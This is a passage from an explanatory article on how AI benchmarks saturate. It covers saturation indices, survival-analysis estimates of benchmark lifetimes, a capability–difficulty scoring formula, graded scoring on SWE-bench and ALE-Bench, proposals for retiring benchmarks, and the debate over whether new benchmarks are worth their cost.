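HLE ranked first and MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, ranked 126th. The two indices disagree on other benchmarks. The sixth version of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, ranked sixth out of 158, whereas Akhtar and colleagues gave LiveCodeBench an *S* of 0.77, or "high" saturation. This is probably because Zhu and colleagues compared strong and weak models together, and a benchmark can separate weak models from strong ones long after the top five have tied.

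Wider use also raises a benchmark's score on the health index. Popularity helped AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test with an average score of about 89%, rank 16th. VentureBeat reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis had removed both AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench from its own index.

The 2% threshold filters noise poorly because it ignores the number of test items. HumanEval, an old programming test, got the maximum value on this component based on only four models. The index of Akhtar and colleagues is more relevant for choosing between the best models, while the health index is more useful for finding tests that suit models of widely varying ability.

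### How long named benchmarks lasted

Four well-known tests show how far scores have moved. The MMLU figures come from the newsletter Understanding AI, and the MATH figures and the starting score for GPQA come from Akhtar and colleagues. The first HLE results come from University of Sydney (2026), and the later one comes from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*.

| Benchmark | Released | Early score | Later score |
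|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | 43.9% (GPT-3) | 86.4% (GPT-4, by 2023) |
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% (GPT-2) | 99.2% (o3, on the MATH-500 subset) |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 38.8% (GPT-4) | 93.2% (Claude Fable 5) |
| HLE | Early 2025 | 8% (o1) | 55.5% (Claude Fable 5) |

When a benchmark counts as saturated depends on the rule used to judge it. On GPQA Diamond, the top five scores that Akhtar and colleagues recorded ranged from 82.9% to 87.7%, which gives an *S* of about 0.8. By their index, saturation was therefore high roughly two years after the benchmark's release. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the test as saturated on 4 September 2026, 34 months after its release.

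HLE's first scores were low partly because its creators tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. Some of the early rise may therefore reflect new models making different mistakes. HLE has not clearly saturated, but Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists a version named HLE-Diamond in place of the full test.

Progress can be much faster than on any of these four. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Claude Fable 5 later reached 88% on the second version of that tier, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored 98%. OpenAI calls the tier saturated because almost no room for improvement is left. A test based on ties might not count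 the tier as saturated, since a model at 98% would be easy to tell apart from four at 75%.

Developers may also abandon a benchmark for reasons other than saturation. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped using it 18 months later because of contamination and faulty tests.

### Why unfinished lives have to count

The comparison by age in the study of 60 benchmarks doesn't measure how fast benchmarks saturate. If ten benchmarks from 2020 each took four years to saturate and ten from 2024 each took one, a snapshot at the end of 2025 would show all 20 saturated and no link with age, even though saturation had become four times as fast. The sample may also lack old benchmarks that developers abandoned after saturation, which would make the older group look less saturated than it was.

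Averaging only known lifetimes can also make benchmarks seem to saturate faster than they do. The blog Live in the Future listed six benchmarks with approximate launch and saturation dates, and put the median life of those launched after 2020 at about two years. Every benchmark on the list had already saturated, so the calculation excluded tests like HLE, which might last much longer.

Suppose three benchmarks saturated after 12, 24 and 30 months, and two others remain unsaturated at 20 and 40 months. The median of the finished lives is 24 months. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool in medical research, also uses the unfinished lives for as long as they have lasted. Each time a benchmark saturates, the estimator multiplies the surviving share by 1 − *d*/*m*, where *d* is the number that saturate at that age and *m* is the number still under observation just before:

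- 12 months: 1 − 1/5 = 0.80
- 24 months: 0.80 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.53
- 30 months: 0.53 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.27

The share first falls below one half at 30 months, so the estimated median life is 30 months instead of 24.

No published study seems to have estimated the lifetimes of AI benchmarks in this way. Zhu and colleagues project a trend in scores, but only 30 days ahead. Akhtar and colleagues call for leaderboard data over time, which would also help distinguish lasting saturation from temporary plateaus.

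Such a study would have to account for the habit that Deveci and Ataman noticed. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that benchmarks are no more likely to saturate soon if companies have stopped reporting results on them. If companies stop reporting results just before a benchmark saturates, the estimated lifetimes will be too long.

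## How to track AI progress when benchmarks saturate

How quickly a benchmark saturates depends on how fast AI is improving, how hard the benchmark's items are, and how much they differ in difficulty. Faster saturation therefore does not by itself show that AI progress has sped up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) separates these influences with a simple formula. The research group Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of capability.

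### What the speed of saturation says about progress

The formula predicts a model's score from its capability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D* and a slope *a*:

score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The score follows an S-shaped curve as capability increases, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The middle is steeper when the items vary less in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

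With a slope of 1.5, two models with capabilities of 2 and 3 score 95% and 99% on an easy benchmark with *D* = 0, a gap of 4 points. On a harder one with *D* = 3, the same difference in capability produces scores of 18% and 50%, a gap of 32 points.

The formula also gives the time a benchmark takes to saturate. If capability grows by *g* units a year, the best score rises from *p*₀ to *p*₁ in

*T* = [ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀))] / (*a* × *g*) years.

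Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. With that rate and an illustrative slope of 1.5, a benchmark takes 5.3 years to go from 10% to 90%. Any of three changes would halve that:

| Change | First score | Slope | Gain per year | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.5 | 0.55 | 5.3 |
| Easier benchmark | 50% | 1.5 | 0.55 | 2.7 |
| Steeper slope | 10% | 3.0 | 0.55 | 2.7 |
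| Faster progress | 10% | 1.5 | 1.10 | 2.7 |

The first score is easy to allow for because it is public. But nobody can estimate the slope from a single benchmark without already knowing how fast the models improved. Ho and colleagues therefore warn that even benchmarks saturating in quick succession can be misleading.

### Linking benchmarks on one scale

They solve this by estimating all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. A program searched for the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

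This only works if some models have taken more than one of the tests. If one group of models took only test A and another took only test B, the data couldn't show which group was better. Adding 5 to the capability of every model in the second group, and to the difficulty of test B, would leave every predicted score unchanged. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks for this reason.

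The shared tests also need to be unsaturated. With a slope of 1.5, the difference between scores of 98% and 99% corresponds to 0.47 units of capability, or about ten months of progress at the estimated rate, while the difference between 50% and 51% corresponds to less than three weeks. A single mislabelled item in a hundred could therefore badly distort a link made near the top of the scale. New benchmarks that nearly every model fails are also hard to place, and Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of these.

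Developers' reports provide less and less of the overlap that linking needs. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined 57 model cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, from seven labs. It focused on results for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Only a third of the agent results on a card were comparable with those for the same lab's previous flagship, meaning that the benchmark, version, subset and test software all matched. A continuous series therefore requires running old models on new tests.

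A single capability number predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained 81% of the variation on average. The remaining errors are partly systematic, since Claude models did better than predicted on coding and worse on a test involving images. The result also depends on which benchmarks are included. For example, splitting one into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

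*General capability*, a forum essay, raises a harder objection, which is that benchmark data may only rank models without showing how far apart they are. Stretching the upper part of the scale would leave the ranking unchanged, but it could turn steady progress into an acceleration. The S-shaped formula rules out such stretching by assumption.

Ho and colleagues found that progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when they ran the same detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. The finding is more credible because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw a similar change in its "time horizon", which measures how long a person would take to do the tasks that a model can complete. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), the time horizon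 has now saturated too and is no longer much help.

### Updating the questions

Another option is the "living" benchmark that Ott and colleagues suggested in 2022. LiveBench regularly updates its questions to limit contamination, but in 2026 it scored 0.99 on the saturation index, higher than MATH-500, whose problems are fixed.

Akhtar and colleagues found its top five models within 1.1 points of each other, at about 79%. The index exaggerates some ties, but not this one, because the gap is smaller than its standard error, which is about 1.8 points even when all 1,000 items are counted in full. They describe the result as stagnation, since 79% is well short of 100%.

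New questions prevent models from repeating answers from their training data, but if they are as hard as the old questions, *D* stays the same and the models remain tied. Harder questions would raise *D*, but then a score of 60% this year would not be comparable to 60% last year.

Re-running a few reference agents is a fairly cheap way to connect an old version of a benchmark to a new one. Dong and colleagues divided ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, into an "old" half and a harder "new" half. Re-running three reference agents linked the halves almost as accurately as re-running every old model, to within 1 to 3 points.

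Akhtar and colleagues still recommend regular updates. They give Dynabench, for which people keep writing questions that fool current models, as an example of a durable design, but it wasn't one of the 60 benchmarks they measured. There is a good case for updating benchmarks to guard against contamination, but only a weak case that this also guards against saturation.

### Scoring results more finely

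SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks and, like SWE-Bench Pro, uses automated tests to pass or fail code that agents write for real software projects. On 1 September 2026, the top ten agents scored within 3.6 points of each other, and Dong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two of them. The best agent solved about 79% of the tasks, but together the ten had solved 91%, so there was still room for scores to rise.

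The ranking had lost most of its meaning almost a year before OpenAI dropped the benchmark. In September 2024, a month after the benchmark came out, the top ten agents spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. In each tier, the benchmark can't separate the leader from any other agent. From March 2025, the top ten formed only one or two tiers.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, using a copy of the results dated 30 July. They compared agents with McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that one agent solves and the other fails. Among the top 30, neighbours in the ranking typically disagreed on 61 tasks, with one agent ahead by a single task. With 61 disagreements, a lead would have to be about 17 tasks, or 3.4 points, to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, and none of the 29 neighbouring pairs came close to that.

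The agents are hard to tell apart because they mostly solve the same tasks. Of the 500 tasks, 285 were solved by all of the top ten agents and 51 by none of them. Only the remaining 164 can distinguish any of the ten, and only 36 of those distinguish the top two.

Faulty tests add to the uncertainty. Other researchers strengthened the tests, which then rejected 17.7% of the median agent's previously accepted solutions. The 91% figure probably includes some of these false passes, so the real headroom may be smaller than it looks. Dong and colleagues found that correcting the verdicts cut the leading tier from 23 agents to five, but didn't separate any agents ranked next to each other.

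A score also depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 SWE-bench tasks depending on the scaffold, a range of 29.8 percentage points, while the whole top 30 spanned 8.8 points. The teams behind the scaffolds also differed in skill and effort, so the software alone may not explain the range. Still, a SWE-bench record is poor evidence that one *model* is better than another.

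Dong and colleagues argue that a pass mark discards too much information. On ALE-Bench, they counted a contest as passed if a model matched the median human contestant. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten formed a single tier. Graded scores from the same runs split those ten models into three tiers. ALE-Bench already uses graded scores officially, so the experiment shows what information it would lose by using a pass mark instead.

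Their own graded score gives 0 to a run that fails a basic validity check. Otherwise it compares the result *J* with a baseline and a strong reference solution:

*s* = log(*J*/*J*_base) / log(*J*_ref/*J*_base), kept between 0 and 3.

Suppose the task is to speed up a program, and the reference solution doubles its speed. A model that makes the program 1.5 times as fast scores 0.58, one that makes it four times as fast scores 2, and one that makes it at least eight times as fast scores 3. If the benchmark only recorded whether a model matched or beat the reference, the last two would get the same score.

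Raising the pass mark is a poor substitute, because a single pass mark can separate only models whose ability is close to it. With the pass mark set at the contest winner's level, the newer models on ALE-Bench split into two tiers, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on everything.

Graded scores didn't help where pass/fail scores still separated the models. On MLE-bench, a set of data-science competitions, pass/fail scoring by medals split the top ten into four tiers, while the graded score split them into three. The way a benchmark combines its task scores can also cancel the benefit of grading. SWE-fficiency tests whether models can speed up real software. Its official graded score put all seven models in one tier, while pass/fail scoring split them into four.

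Many tasks also have no measured quantity that could be scored on a finer scale. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, compare a measured quantity with a threshold. None of the tasks in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified do. Finer scoring therefore can't improve SWE-bench Verified unless someone rewrites its tasks, and adding more tasks with better tests would be a more direct fix.

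### Retiring benchmarks and writing them into law

Companies have little reason to give up a benchmark that makes their models look good, and its creators may have moved on. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) proposes seven grounds for retiring a benchmark: saturation, contamination, unbalanced answers, many labelling errors, a task that no longer matters, an assumption that no longer holds, and changes in the meaning of words or labels. Some faults are better repaired. An earlier check of MMLU found errors in 57% of the virology questions examined but only 6.5% of all questions, which is a reason to fix or drop virology before retiring the whole test.

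Their proposal would have a benchmark's creators or an outside body assess it, publish a report with a timetable and alternatives, and notify users. The report would also explain how to read old results, and developers could appeal an outside body's decision. The proposal sets no numerical thresholds. A test for ties could provide a threshold for saturation, but it would be wise to wait for several generations of models, because a stagnating benchmark can become useful again.

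Retiring a benchmark is harder once it is part of a law. In their slides, Akhtar and colleagues warn that officials often can't update fixed lists of benchmarks as quickly as the benchmarks go out of date. They consider a saturated benchmark with known flaws the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about capabilities is settled. A sound test of dangerous knowledge can saturate too, and a regulator then can't tell a model that barely reaches the top score from a much more capable one.

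San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office keep a list of retired benchmarks for safety-critical abilities and review it periodically. Companies would then have to update their model cards by a deadline. This seems more workable than naming approved tests in legislation, although the office would need enough staff to keep the list current.

### The dispute over how much saturation matters

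Esposito and Zhang make the pessimistic case in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026). In their model, an item is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best AI systems. As those systems improve, only a few very hard items remain informative, and few experts can write new ones. They also expect too little investment in public benchmarks, because everyone benefits from a good one but its producer bears the cost.

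The SWE-bench results fit the first part of this argument well, but the evidence on cost is weaker. Esposito and Zhang assume that the price of a useful item rises ever more steeply with difficulty, and support this with pay data from micro1, a company that supplies expert evaluators. The pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This shows that scarce expertise costs more, but not that the cost of benchmarks will outrun their value. Micro1 also has a commercial interest in presenting such experts as indispensable.

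Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, and Tom Adamczewski, an engineer there, responded to the pessimists on Epoch AI's podcast. They accept that costs are rising. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls the old format of short, easily graded text questions obsolete, and also predicts that its replacements will take more time and money. But Adamczewski expects the benefits to grow too, because knowing what AI systems can do matters more as they become more powerful. If every other benchmark were saturated, a team with one that still worked would have something very valuable.

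Burnham adds that even a benchmark that models solve completely on the day of its release turns a vague impression of progress into a definite result. He also thinks careful work can still delay saturation, and gives the example of GPQA, whose expert-written questions lasted about two years, through the arrival of reasoning models. To avoid wasting months, he recommends testing current models on a few sample tasks before building the rest.

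Epoch AI builds benchmarks, so it has an interest in this debate too. Still, Burnham's point holds for anyone asking whether AI can do a particular kind of task, provided the test is sound. It doesn't help someone who wants to know which of two leading models is better or how fast they are improving, because that requires a benchmark on which models still score differently. Neither side has measured whether the cost of such benchmarks is rising faster than their value.

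Both sides can draw evidence from MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR. A model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation and a working copy that it can run any number of times, and its version must produce exactly the same output. Adamczewski had intended the benchmark to be very hard, but models solved many of the early tasks while it was still in development. In April 2026, two months before the full launch, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented preliminary results as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take weeks.

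Making the tasks took months of skilled work, and some were out of date before release. The rest are expensive to run. One attempt took 19 days and cost $2,600, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

Burnham considers the early successes a win for benchmarking because they revealed an ability the designers hadn't expected. But the "weeks" figure is Adamczewski's guess, since nobody timed people on the tasks. The designers can also make harder versions by choosing ever larger programs. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks.

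Epoch AI has since dropped the smallest programs from its regularly updated leaderboard, which now has 15 programs, each in two programming languages. This makes the test harder, but with only 30 tasks, its scores are not very precise. If each task counts as a pass or a fail, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, so two leading models could be statistically tied on MirrorCode long before either has solved it.
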